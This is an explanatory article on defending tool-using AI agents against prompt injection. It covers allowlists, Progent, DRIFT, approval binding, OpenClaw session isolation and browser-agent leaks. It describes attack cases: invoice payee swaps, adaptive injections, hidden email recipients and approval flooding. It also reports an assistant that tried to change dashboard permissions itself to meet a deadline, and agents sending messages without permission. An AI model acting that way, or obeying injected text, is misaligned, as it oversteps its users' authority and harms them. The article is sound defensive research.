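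To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built a LangChain agent with a mocked merchant account and gave it a fixed model output that called for changing the payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change, and so did LlamaIndex in a companion test.

He presents this as a missing default and does not claim a vulnerability in any of the products. LangChain has optional middleware that pauses for human review, and developers can write their own checks. The audit did not cover any checks Stripe's remote servers may perform. Still, a developer who connects a payment tool and relies on the defaults has built a confused deputy.

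The gap would matter less if models rarely output such calls. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic presented the dangerous action as something the user's task required. The 15 flagship models attempted it at a mean rate of 18.9%, and the 12 cheaper models, which companies are more likely to use for high volumes of traffic, at 60.3%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o-mini. The wording of the injection also affected the results. GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28% of trials after a crude injection and in all of them after one that fitted the task. These rates count attempts in a sandbox, not real losses, and come from one author's collection of single-turn scenarios.

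### ScopeGate's five checks

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a small program between the model and the tools. No model takes part in its decisions. It applies five rules to each call:

1. **Scope.** The operator's policy must list the tool. The payment tool is there, so the call continues.
2. **Authorization.** Each restricted argument must have a value on the operator's allowlist. The thief's account is not on it, so ScopeGate refuses the payment at this point.
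3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be a finite number between zero and a fixed maximum.
4. **Idempotency.** Calls that could do harm if repeated must arrive with a trusted key that identifies the operation. This limits repeated payments when an agent gets stuck in a loop.
5. **Default deny.** A call runs only if it passes every check, and any error counts as a refusal.

An early version of the money check allowed calls whose amount was NaN ("not a number"), a special value in programming languages for which every comparison is false. The check blocked a call only if the amount was above the ceiling, and that comparison is false for NaN. The corrected version requires the amount $a$ to satisfy $0 \le a \le \text{ceiling}$, which NaN cannot do.

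ScopeGate allowed none of 48 prepared calls designed to bypass it. Mellafe Zuvic then had the model GLM-5.2 attack it for 40 rounds and showed the model the reason for each refusal. The model produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

For a fixed rule, trials like these mostly test the implementation, because the rule only checks whether an account is on the list, however convincing the email is. The NaN bug shows that the implementation needs testing, but these tests were small. All payments were mocked, the tool's author designed the tests, and no outside team has reported a longer attack. Ten legitimate calls are also too few to show that ScopeGate rarely refuses legitimate calls. If it wrongly refused one in four, it would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten.

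### Why the model cannot write its own limits

ScopeGate works only if the model cannot influence the allowlist. If the model could add accounts to the list, the email that made it choose the thief's account could also make it add that account first, and the check would pass. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly. This rules out a list that a model drafted before deployment, one that the harness fills in at the start of a session, and one that the harness refreshes from an address the model can write to.

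The same reasoning applies to a coding agent's configuration files. CVE-2025-53773, a vulnerability in GitHub Copilot, shows that an agent must not have write access to its own permission settings.

Such a strict rule is hard to follow. The operator has to know every legitimate payee in advance, and an allowlist that covers all of a user's tasks permits more than any one task needs. For example, the agent should be allowed to send mail when the user asks it to email Alice, but not when the user asks it to summarise the inbox.

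### Progent

Two research systems, Progent and DRIFT, relax the rule by letting a model write the policy. The model writes the first version from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written.

In Shi, He and colleagues' *Progent* (2025), a language model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet stated conditions. An ordinary program then checks every call against the forbidding rules first and the allowing rules second, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

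A policy written this early is often incomplete. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. When the agent reads the list, it finds that it must summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The agent now needs tools that the policy does not allow, and it learned of this need from an email.

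Progent handles this with an update after each informative tool result. A model first decides whether an update may be necessary without seeing the result. If so, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. Progent applies the new policy $P'$ automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

which means that $P'$ allows nothing new. Shi and colleagues call this a narrowing. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the permitted calls can therefore only shrink:

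$$A(P^{(0)}) \supseteq A(P^{(1)}) \supseteq A(P^{(2)}) \supseteq \dots$$

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true at once, compares the new policy with the old one. For each tool, it checks whether the new policy would accept any arguments that the old one would refuse.

In the example, adding the mail-reading and Slack tools expands the agent's permissions. Restricting Slack messages to the user's own account narrows them, and Progent applies that change without approval. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox. If the injection also causes the model that writes updates to propose permission to send email, that change is an expansion, and an approver can refuse it.

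This comparison addresses an earlier criticism in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which warned that malicious tool results could lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen the policy. The current version of Progent can still propose a looser policy but cannot adopt one without approval.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. They approved every policy expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the solver's comparison blocked nothing, and the results measure how well GPT-4o writes policies. Without updates to the initial policy, the AgentDojo rate was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy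 and every expansion, it was zero.

Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few decisions to make. However, the test setup allowed non-sensitive reading tools from the start, and tasks with less predictable steps would need more expansions.

### DRIFT

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among three components. One is a planner, which reads only the user's request and produces an expected sequence of tool calls. For each call, it writes a checklist of the required arguments and where their values should come from. If the user asks to book a flight from Paris to London, the checklist catches an injected booking from London to New York, which a list of permitted tools would miss.

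A validator compares each call with the plan. It allows a call that departs from the plan if the tool only reads data. If the tool changes data or contacts a third party, a language model judges whether the call fits the user's intent, and DRIFT asks the user if the model judges that it doesn't. In the experiments, asking the user counted as a refusal. The third component, an isolator, is a model that looks for instructions in tool results that conflict with the user's request and has them masked before they enter the agent's memory.

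Li and colleagues added the components one at a time to an agent running on GPT-4o-mini in AgentDojo:

| Configuration | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Planner | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Planner and validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Planner, validator and isolator | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

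The fixed plan stopped most attacks, but it also prevented the agent from completing about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete. These failures were concentrated in tasks of three or more steps, where the agent has to adapt to what it finds. The validator allowed the agent to complete most of the failed tasks but let more attacks through.

The systems differ in what makes the final decision. The text an agent reads cannot make Progent's solver classify an expansion of permissions as a narrowing. When DRIFT's agent departs from the plan, a model decides whether to allow the departure, so the outcome again depends on how well a model resists manipulation by the text it reads.

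Progent's decisions are still only as good as its policy. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu et al., 2026), which shares an author with Progent, describes Progent's guarantees as relative to the policy. It also points out that constraints on tool calls don't protect the model's judgement. For example, flattering text in a paper could make a reviewing agent too generous without causing any forbidden calls.

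### AutoDojo's comparison of defences

Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks against defences that rely on prompts, training or classifiers, but not against systems that restrict tool calls. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds. Its attacking model writes an injection and revises it over six rounds, using only its success rate as feedback. The table gives results for an agent using GPT-4o-mini in three of AgentDojo's four settings. "Static" refers to the benchmark's fixed attack.

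| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PIGuard | Removes suspicious sentences | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Removes suspicious sentences | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Rewrites tool results | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
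| Progent | Restricts calls | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Restricts calls and masks text | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where arguments come from | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | Tracks where arguments come from | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

The filters were much less effective than they had seemed once the attack adapted, while its success rate against the system-level defences stayed below 8%. Rewording an injection can hide it from a classifier, but it doesn't change which tools Progent's policy allows. The attack's success rate against DRIFT more than doubled, probably because some of DRIFT's parts are models that judge text.

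Progent and DRIFT both did worse in Ma and colleagues' tests than in their own papers. Progent's team had used a stronger agent model, and Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's workspace setting. Ma and colleagues' figures for both systems may still be too low, because they developed the attacks against a different supporting model from the one in the final test. They report single runs without confidence intervals, so small differences in the table mean little. Ma also led the work on ROPE, and two members of the team worked on DRIFT.

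Task completion fell much more on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. A GPT-4o-mini agent completed 46.7% of the tasks undefended, 18.3% with DRIFT, and 6.7% with Progent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and Progent, the figure was 1.7%. A policy drawn from the request evidently works best when the request already determines most of the steps. It also depends on the request staying intact, which is uncertain in a long session once a summary has replaced the earlier turns.

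A more resistant model changes the trade-off. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the adaptive attack succeeded only 1.8% of the time with no defence. Progent reduced this to 0.5%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 70.2% to 63.2%. The average gain is small, so the reason to use Progent with this model is to limit the damage from the rare attack that works.

### When the right account is only in the bill

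One of AgentDojo's tasks is to pay the bill in a named file. The user states the action, but the account and the amount are only in the file, as with Bob's invoice. Ma and colleagues call such tasks "param-open", and they count 36 among the 57 AgentDojo tasks they used.

When an agent has to open a file to learn which account a bill should be paid to, a policy written beforehand cannot name that account. A policy that allows payments to any account also allows payment to a thief's, and one that allows no payments leaves the bill unpaid until someone approves expanding the policy.

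Progent could start with a rule that permits one payment to any account, then limit it to the account listed on the bill. Because that update only removes permissions, the solver would class it as a narrowing and Progent would apply it automatically. If a thief had altered the bill, the policy would now allow a payment only to the thief. DRIFT's checklist has a similar weakness. If it requires the account to come from the bill, the thief's account meets the requirement.

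Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limit by excluding attacks that need no more privilege than the user's task. The filters don't solve the problem either. Ma and colleagues traced a run of the bill task with the PIGuard classifier installed. The altered bill contained no sentence that read as an instruction, so PIGuard passed it unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled. The authorization boundary failed because nothing compared the payment account with an independent record.

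Eleven of AutoDojo's 16 banking tasks are param-open. Adaptive attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 67.4% of the time with no defense and 10.4% of the time with either Progent or DRIFT. The 10.4% rate probably understates the risk for Bob's invoice. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attack goal, so the attacker often wants something the user never requested, which a policy derived from the request can refuse. An attacker who wants only to replace the payee in a requested payment has an easier task.

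CaMeL and ROPE block all the banking attacks because they restrict where a sensitive argument may come from. Applied strictly, the same restriction would block payment of a legitimate bill if the account appears only in that bill. Unless the system has another source for the account, such as a supplier register or the record of earlier payments, it has to refuse the payment or ask someone.

### Approving the next message or this message

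The usual method is to ask someone to approve the call, and Codex's Ask mode does so for nearly half of the outcomes that AuthorityLens examined. How much protection this gives depends first on what the approval covers.

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) illustrates the point with two small agents whose properties he proved in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs. Each agent reads an email, waits for a user called Alice to approve a reply, and sends it. Each agent's memory also holds private data that Alice never intends to send.

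In the first agent, Tool Approval, Alice's approval permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever its arguments. An attacker's email asks for the private data, and the model obeys after Alice has approved her reply but before the agent sends it. The monitor finds an unused approval and lets the message through to the attacker. This uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks Alice's own reply.

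The second agent, Call Approval, differs only in that Alice approves the exact arguments. The agent can send an injected message only if it is identical to the reply she approved, so the attacker learns nothing new from its contents. Dongol proves that the contents and order of this agent's messages reveal no more than those of an agent whose model never obeys untrusted content.

A very small leak remains, because an attacker who can time the messages can learn whether the private data equals the approved reply. If they are equal, the injected call succeeds and the reply leaves one step early.

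For the invoice, approving "pay this amount to this account" prevents the model from choosing the account after the user has agreed, which "you may make the next payment" would allow. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) note in *Approve What, Exactly?* that European payment rules require something similar for people. The code that authorizes a remote payment must be linked to the amount and payee the payer sees, and changing either invalidates the code.

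Many agent runtimes, the programs that execute an agent's calls, do not meet this standard. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of them and could measure the link between approval and execution in eight. In four of those eight, the call could still change after approval. They also judged that none of the ten produces a record of approval that an outsider could verify.

### Who writes the question

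Approval of an exact call is of little use if the agent leaves something out when describing the call to the approver, and of no use if the agent can give the approval itself. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops enterprise AI products, describes a test with no attacker, in which an assistant was supposed to file requests for access to a company dashboard. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to change the permissions directly. Vuppala recommends that each confirmation cover one request and expire if unused, and that risky requests need something the agent cannot produce, such as a passkey tap.

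Kodathala and colleagues built such a system, called ASU, which handles a call in four steps:

1. A gateway on a separate machine puts the tool name, arguments and context into a standard form, $\Delta$, and computes a fingerprint $h = H(\Delta)$. A change to any argument would change the fingerprint.
2. The gateway creates the approval card from $\Delta$. The agent may add an explanation, but it appears in a box marked as untrusted.
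3. If the user agrees, a passkey on the user's phone signs a message that commits to $h$.
4. The gateway executes the call it stored, once, and accepts no replacement from the agent.

This method stopped every attempt to substitute a different call or reuse an approval in 27,108 scripted trials and 609 attacks from AgentDojo. Attacks that relied on a false description succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the card, even against a simulated approver that compared the card with the task. The success rate was 3% when the gateway wrote the card.

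In these experiments, the phone added no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation window on the agent's own machine, though only a separate device would help if an attacker controlled that machine. Kodathala and colleagues did not test human users, so the figures show what the designs make possible but not how often people would notice an attack.

### Approval fatigue and model reviewers

The high acceptance rate Anthropic reported for permission prompts may be a sign of fatigue, or it could mean that most requests are harmless. Incident reports give more direct evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request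 to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

These counts cover only reported failures, so they don't measure how often automatic approval leads to harm. They are consistent with a survey of approval designs, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which finds that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. Richer displays, such as a preview of file changes, appear mainly when an agent edits files or proposes a whole plan.

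Products reduce prompts by letting users approve a tool for a session or longer, which recreates the weakness of Tool Approval on a larger scale. Some proposed systems would instead learn a user's preferences from past answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than trust. Participants also described agents that did more than asked while staying inside the permitted workspace, where no prompt would appear.

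A compromised agent can deliberately tire a human approver by sending many requests. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in seven runtimes, and none of them limited such floods within a run. ASU does limit them, but flooding still succeeded at rates between 0.45 and 0.60 against a simulated human approver. Progent's zero attack success with human review assumes that the reviewer examines every expansion, so it may not hold under flooding.

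Codex and Claude Code can use a reviewing model in place of a person, which avoids reviewer fatigue. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 current models in this role, and again the result depended on who wrote the card describing the action. The models caught 30% of the attacks when the agent wrote it and 98% when the gateway did. In one case, the user had asked the agent to email a report to a manager, and the agent added a hidden recipient. All 15 models approved the email when the agent's description omitted the added recipient, but refused it when the gateway's card listed both recipients.

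The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, although Kodathala and colleagues attribute most of these refusals to placeholder text in their test material. The experiment used the researchers' own cards and did not test the reviewers inside Codex or Claude Code, which may see more or less of the session.

An unrequested recipient is easy to spot because the user named the right one in the request. The thief's account number on Bob's invoice is harder to spot. The gateway's card would show the number accurately, but neither a person nor a model could tell that it was wrong without another record of the supplier's bank details.

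## What does session isolation separate, and what does it leave shared?

Session isolation is meant to stop an assistant from sharing one user's confidential messages with another user. For example, if two colleagues, Alice and Bob, message the same office assistant, it may check every payment correctly and still tell Bob what Alice wrote to it in confidence.

A session is a stretch of interaction that shares one context. Isolating Alice's session from Bob's can prevent disclosure, in which Alice's data reaches Bob, and interference, in which Bob's text steers what the agent does for Alice. A system may prevent one but not the other. For example, if Bob cannot read Alice's messages but can write to a file that her session loads, he can still give her agent instructions.

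### Six layers of a session

In agent harnesses, "session" mainly means the transcript, the record of earlier turns that the model rereads at each step. A running agent has other layers that sessions may share, and different software keeps sessions separate at each layer.

| Layer | What isolation means | What enforces it | Harm it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The model reads only the earlier turns of its own session | The harness, when it picks a transcript for each message | Disclosure and interference through the conversation |
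| Long-term memory | Notes saved for one user do not load for another | The harness or the memory store, if it files notes by user | The same two harms, days or months later |
| Files | A session cannot open another session's working files | Operating-system permissions, or separate storage for each container | Disclosure through reading, interference through planted text |
| Process or virtual machine | Code run in one session cannot inspect or alter another's programs | The operating system, or the software that runs the virtual machines | Disclosure and tampering by code the agent runs |
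| Credentials | Each session acts with its own user's permissions | The services that check the credentials | Bob reading or changing Alice's accounts through the agent |
| Browser profile | One user's or task's logins do not serve another | The browser, through separate profiles | The agent acting on websites under someone else's login |

A product can isolate any of these and share the rest. Two conversations may have separate transcripts but use the same mailbox password, or run on separate machines but load the same notes.

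### How OpenClaw chooses a session

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and message through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other apps. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its central program, the gateway, as both the hub for messages and a key trust boundary. When a message arrives, the gateway builds a text string called a session key from facts about where the message came from, then loads the transcript stored under that key.

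The `dmScope` setting determines which facts go into the key for direct messages. OpenClaw's *Session management* lists four values. The key patterns below come from openclaw.im, which appears to carry an older copy of the documentation. Newer versions use `direct` instead of `dm`. In this example, Alice writes from WhatsApp and Telegram, and Bob writes only from WhatsApp.

| Scope | Pattern of the key | What Alice and Bob see |
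|---|---|---|
| `main` (default) | `agent:<agentId>:main` | One conversation. The agent can repeat Alice's messages to Bob, and Bob's messages can affect its replies to Alice. |
| `per-peer` | `agent:<agentId>:dm:<peerId>` | Bob has his own conversation. Alice has one if both apps give her the same identifier, and otherwise two. |
| `per-channel-peer` | `agent:<agentId>:<channel>:dm:<peerId>` | Bob has one conversation and Alice has two, one for each app. |
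| `per-account-channel-peer` | `agent:<agentId>:<channel>:<accountId>:dm:<peerId>` | The same, with a further split if the agent has several accounts on one app. |

The peer is the sender, and the account is the one the agent uses. If an office gives its agent one WhatsApp number for sales and another for support, only the last scope keeps Alice's messages to the two numbers apart. Since the `per-peer` key leaves out the app, it could in principle also put two people in the same session if they have the same identifier on different apps.

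If an isolating scope would give Alice separate conversations for her WhatsApp and Telegram identities, the operator can link the identities so that she has one conversation. Linking two different people's identities by mistake would put both people into one transcript.

The default, `main`, suits a personal agent because its owner can ask a question on a phone and continue on a laptop. According to OpenClaw's *The main session*, the agent also receives short notices there of activity in its group chats, can read those chats, and can recall content from its other private sessions. The isolating scopes turn off the group notices, as well as recall unless the operator enables it.

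When an agent has more than one user, the same default exposes each user's conversation to the others. OpenClaw warns that without isolation, "Alice's private messages would be visible to Bob", and recommends `per-channel-peer`. The setup program leaves the scope unset, so `main` applies, and a personal agent can become unsafe simply because its owner lets a colleague use it. OpenClaw's security audit recommends a change when it detects several people sending direct messages, but the operator has to run the audit and follow the advice.

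Each group chat has its own key, built from the app and the group's identifier, and groups stay separate from each other by default. An operator can route a group into the main session, which merges the group's transcript with the owner's.

### Why the key grants no permission

A session key identifies a conversation. In the `per-channel-peer` scope, the key for Alice's WhatsApp conversation consists of the agent's name, the app and her phone number, and Bob probably knows all three. If the gateway accepted the key as proof of permission, Bob could reach her conversation by supplying it. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* therefore calls the key "a routing selector, not an authorization token", and permission has to come from a separate check on who is asking.

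An earlier version of OpenClaw lacked that check in one place. OSV's *GHSA-9p93-7j67-5pc2* (2026), a security advisory from March, concerns a web address for stopping a session, which contained the session's key. The key identified the session, and the caller needed a valid access token. The authorization boundary failed because the gateway did not check whether that token carried the administrator permission required to stop a session.

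The same problem arises in the connections between agents and tools. Agentgateway is a program that relays these connections using a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In agentgateway, a session identifier can recover an existing connection to a server. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the program therefore checks which server it saved for that session before it applies the current request's authorization settings. The July 2026 version of MCP removes protocol sessions, which makes this particular check unnecessary.

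OpenClaw also keeps its permission rules partly independent of the transcript. Under `main`, a WhatsApp message and a message typed at the owner's computer share one history. But according to OpenClaw's *Channel routing*, the sandbox and tool rules use a second key, derived from the account and the direct chat, so that the WhatsApp message is not treated as local.

### What separate transcripts leave shared

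If the operator follows the advice and chooses `per-channel-peer`, Alice and Bob have separate conversations with one agent, which has one set of tools. OpenClaw states that everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares the authority delegated to it. The agent has the same ambient authority in both conversations, so if it can search the office mailbox, Bob can ask it to search for Alice's letters.

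In group chats, operators can gate capabilities by person by listing the tools available to each sender. For example, they can let Alice run commands but not Bob. Any tool on Bob's list still uses the agent's credentials.

Transcripts may also remain readable from other sessions. OpenClaw's session tools let an agent list, read and search conversations. By default, any agent running outside a sandbox can use them on every session on the gateway, including other users' sessions. The scope setting keeps Alice's messages out of the context that the gateway loads for Bob, but the agent can still fetch them with a tool call in Bob's session. An operator can restrict the session tools to one agent's sessions or to the current session. Alice and Bob use the same agent, so only the current-session restriction would keep their conversations separate.

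Memory is the third route. OpenClaw agents keep long-term notes in `MEMORY.md`, which OpenClaw loads into every new session. If the agent records something Alice said, Bob's next session can start with it. A note that came from Bob's text may also influence Alice's agent later.

OpenClaw's incognito sessions show that isolating one layer of a session does not necessarily isolate the others. An incognito session keeps its transcript in the computer's memory and deletes it within 24 hours, but the agent keeps its normal tools, so any file it writes stays on disk. When the session runs on OpenAI's Codex, OpenClaw warns that Codex also writes each message to its own diagnostic log and that OpenClaw cannot prevent this.

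### Why distrustful users need separate gateways

OpenClaw supports a single trust boundary per gateway, meaning one operator or a team whose members trust each other, rather than trying to close each of these routes with per-user tools, notes and session permissions. It offers roles for named teammates but describes them as guardrails for collaboration. Users who might attack each other need separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

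OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* recommends that anyone hosting several customers give each one a separate, complete installation, which the project calls a cell. Each cell has its own gateway, container, credentials, files and messaging accounts. Bob's agent then has no tool that reaches Alice's transcripts and no credential for her mailbox, unless somebody gives it one.

Containers share the host's operating-system kernel, so OpenClaw suggests stronger isolation, such as virtual machines, for riskier workloads, and separate machines for hostile customers. Even with these measures, whoever runs the host can read the cells' data and replace their software. A cell also has unrestricted outgoing network access by default, so an agent compromised by prompt injection can still send its own customer's data to outsiders.

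This design costs more to run and complicates sharing an agent. If an office wants one assistant for everyone, either all users share the assistant's authority or the assistant must use credentials specific to each user, as in AWS's design for Sales and Finance.

These boundaries also depend on who can change the settings. Early OpenClaw versions let the agent edit most of the gateway's configuration, blocking only listed items. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, version 2026.4.23 fixed this flaw by rejecting the agent's edits to all but a short list of settings. The advisory's reasoning is that the model is not a trusted principal, even when the owner started the session. The agent can still edit the rules on when a group message must mention it, so it keeps some influence over what can trigger it.

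### Who can trigger the agent and whose text it reads

By default, an OpenClaw agent answers a stranger's direct message with a pairing code and ignores the stranger until the owner approves. In groups, it accepts messages by default only from listed senders, who must also mention the agent. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* calls these checks trigger authorization and distinguishes them from context visibility, which concerns what other text reaches the model with an accepted message.

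Suppose Alice, an approved sender, replies to a stranger's post in a group and asks the agent about it. The stranger could not have triggered the agent, but the quoted post enters the context with Alice's question, along with any injection it contains. By default, OpenClaw passes on quotes, thread history and forwarded material regardless of who wrote them. OpenClaw's *Groups* describes two stricter settings: one admits such text only from approved senders, and the other also admits the one message that the sender explicitly quoted.

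Even the strictest setting covers only material from the chat app. An emailed invoice or a web page reaches the agent through a tool, and its author never goes through pairing. A list of approved senders therefore helps stop curious strangers from asking the agent for things, but it does little against someone who emails the agent's owner.

Approval in one place should not count in another, but OpenClaw has had bugs that allowed this. Two advisories from March 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-jv6r-27ww-4gw4* (2026) and GitLab's *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm* (2026), describe how people whom the owner had approved for direct messages also passed the check for groups. The second flaw affected BlueBubbles, a connection to Apple's iMessage. Under OpenClaw's current rule, a pairing approval applies only to direct messages, and group senders must be listed separately.

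The project classed the BlueBubbles flaw as an inconsistency in authorization and said that it did not break a boundary between tenants. This follows from its trust model, in which one gateway was never supposed to serve tenants who distrust each other. Still, if an owner had listed the members of a group, someone not on the list could give the agent orders in that group.

### One virtual machine per session

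A hosted service can isolate computation much more strongly than OpenClaw's default does. For example, it can run each session in a new microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly and has its own operating-system kernel, and destroy the microVM when the session ends. If Bob's agent runs malicious code, that code can damage files and programs inside Bob's microVM. To reach Alice's, it would have to break through the software that separates the virtual machines, which is much harder than opening a file in a shared folder.

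What each isolated environment contains matters as much as how strongly it is isolated. *Sandboxes*, a guide from the cloud provider Unikraft, describes running an entire OpenClaw gateway in one microVM. This protects the provider's other customers, but all the gateway's conversations still share that machine. OpenAI lets developers choose a hosted environment when they create an agent session, but they can't tell from that choice alone whether two sessions share a machine.

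OpenClaw can run each group session in its own container while the owner's direct messages run on the host with full tools. The project describes this as one agent "brain" with a shared workspace and memory but two levels of access to the computer. It recommends a second agent if personal and public material must never mix.

Even a perfect microVM does not isolate the resources that sessions share outside it. If the service gives every machine the same mailbox token, Bob's agent can read Alice's mail from inside Bob's machine without escaping it. If all the machines load notes from one database, text that Bob's agent saves can appear in Alice's context. The virtual machine software would not detect a violation in either case, because the mail server and the database answered valid requests.

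Isolation between sessions also does not stop an injection that stays inside one session. In the invoice example, the supplier's email, the user's request and the payment tool are all in the same session and on the same machine, so the thief needs no access to anyone else's session. Destroying the machine afterwards deletes the agent's files but does not reverse the payment. The next session starts with a fresh context and usually with all its tools restored, which is safe only if no untrusted text carried over from the earlier session.

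### Browser agents and the same-origin policy

Web browsers have long isolated sites from one another within a single user's profile. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin (roughly, one website) cannot freely read data from another. If a user has a malicious page open in one tab and their bank account in another, the malicious page's script cannot read the balance.

An agent inside the browser can read tabs from different sites. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026, reports the security company's tests of several such browsers. The agents' requests carried the user's cookies. In one test, an injection on an untrusted page led the agent to fetch personal information from a second site where the user was logged in, then send it out. The same-origin policy still restricted the page's script, but the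 agent held content from both sites in the same context.

Trail of Bits describes the paths as flows between four zones: the agent's chat context, the third-party servers that run the model, the websites the user visits, and the wider internet. The leak required three flows: untrusted text entered the context, private data from a logged-in site entered the same context, and a request carried that data out. Blocking any one of them would have prevented the leak.

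Data can also reach an attacker without being stolen. In another test, a page caused the agent to log the user into an attacker's account. The user might then enter private information there, thinking the account was their own. The failure was in the browser profile, where the agent could change the user's logins as well as use them.

One quick remedy is for developers to give the agent a separate browser with no access to the user's cookies, history or stored data. The agent then cannot read the user's bank page or do anything useful there. Asking the user to log in again inside the agent's browser restores some of the agent's usefulness, but it is less convenient and gives up some isolation.

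For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes to extend the same-origin policy to the agent. The browser would record the set $O$ of origins whose content has entered the chat, with each attached file counting as an origin of its own. The set of origins $R(O)$ to which the agent may then send requests would be

$$R(O) = \begin{cases} \text{all origins} & \text{if } O = \varnothing, \\ \{o\} & \text{if } O = \{o\}, \\ \varnothing & \text{if } |O| \ge 2. \end{cases}$$

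An agent with an empty context may contact any site. After it reads one site, it may contact only that site. If its context holds content from two sites, the agent may not contact any, because nobody can tell which of the two influenced the model. Web search returns text from many sites at once, so the agent could use it only at the start.

The rule does not depend on the model's judgement, and it would have blocked the leak between sites. But it would also stop a browser agent from paying an emailed invoice, because once the agent has opened the webmail page, it may contact only the webmail site, and the bank is a different origin. The agent could not compare prices in two shops for the same reason. Trail of Bits acknowledges that the proposal needs further research and careful design.

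An origin is also too large a unit for sites where many people write. On Instagram, for example, an attacker and the victim's friends all share one origin. Trail of Bits sent a test user a malicious Instagram message, and the user's agent followed it and gathered contact names and parts of other messages. The extended policy would stop the agent from sending this data to an outside server, but it would still permit requests to Instagram, so the agent could pass the data on in an Instagram chat.

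Trail of Bits named no products because the affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and vendors agree on how and when to publish. Users cannot tell which browsers the findings apply to or whether the vendors have since fixed the problems. Anthropic's browser tests found low attack rates, but they measure how often a model follows a page's instructions, not what the browser would let the model reach if it did.

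### What OpenClaw's users and developers report

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied which security problems people report with OpenClaw. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and used two language models to pick out 1,218 candidates, of which human reviewers kept 162. The reviewers also kept 180 of the 358 security-tagged issues in OpenClaw's GitHub repository. The team then labelled each report with one or more entries from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and grouped the 521 resulting labels into eight categories.

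| Category | Labels | Share | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | Open gateways, weak logins, agents that exceed their permissions |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Keys, chats or files that reach the wrong people or logs |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Untrusted content that influences the model or its tools |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | Add-ons that run unsafe code with the agent's privileges |
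| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Poorly protected passwords and tokens |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | Services that accept connections from the internet |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | Loops that consume money or computing time |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Missing logs, alerts or approvals |

Access problems outnumber injections by about two to one. One user, for example, connected the agent to Discord and Telegram and reported that it began sending messages without permission. This fits OpenClaw's observation that most failures happen because someone messaged the bot and it did what they asked.

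None of the categories corresponds to session isolation. If Bob received Alice's messages, a user's report of it could count under Access, Exposure or both, so the table gives no rate for such leaks. Reddit posts also carry more weight in the shares than GitHub issues, because each post received about two labels and each issue about one.

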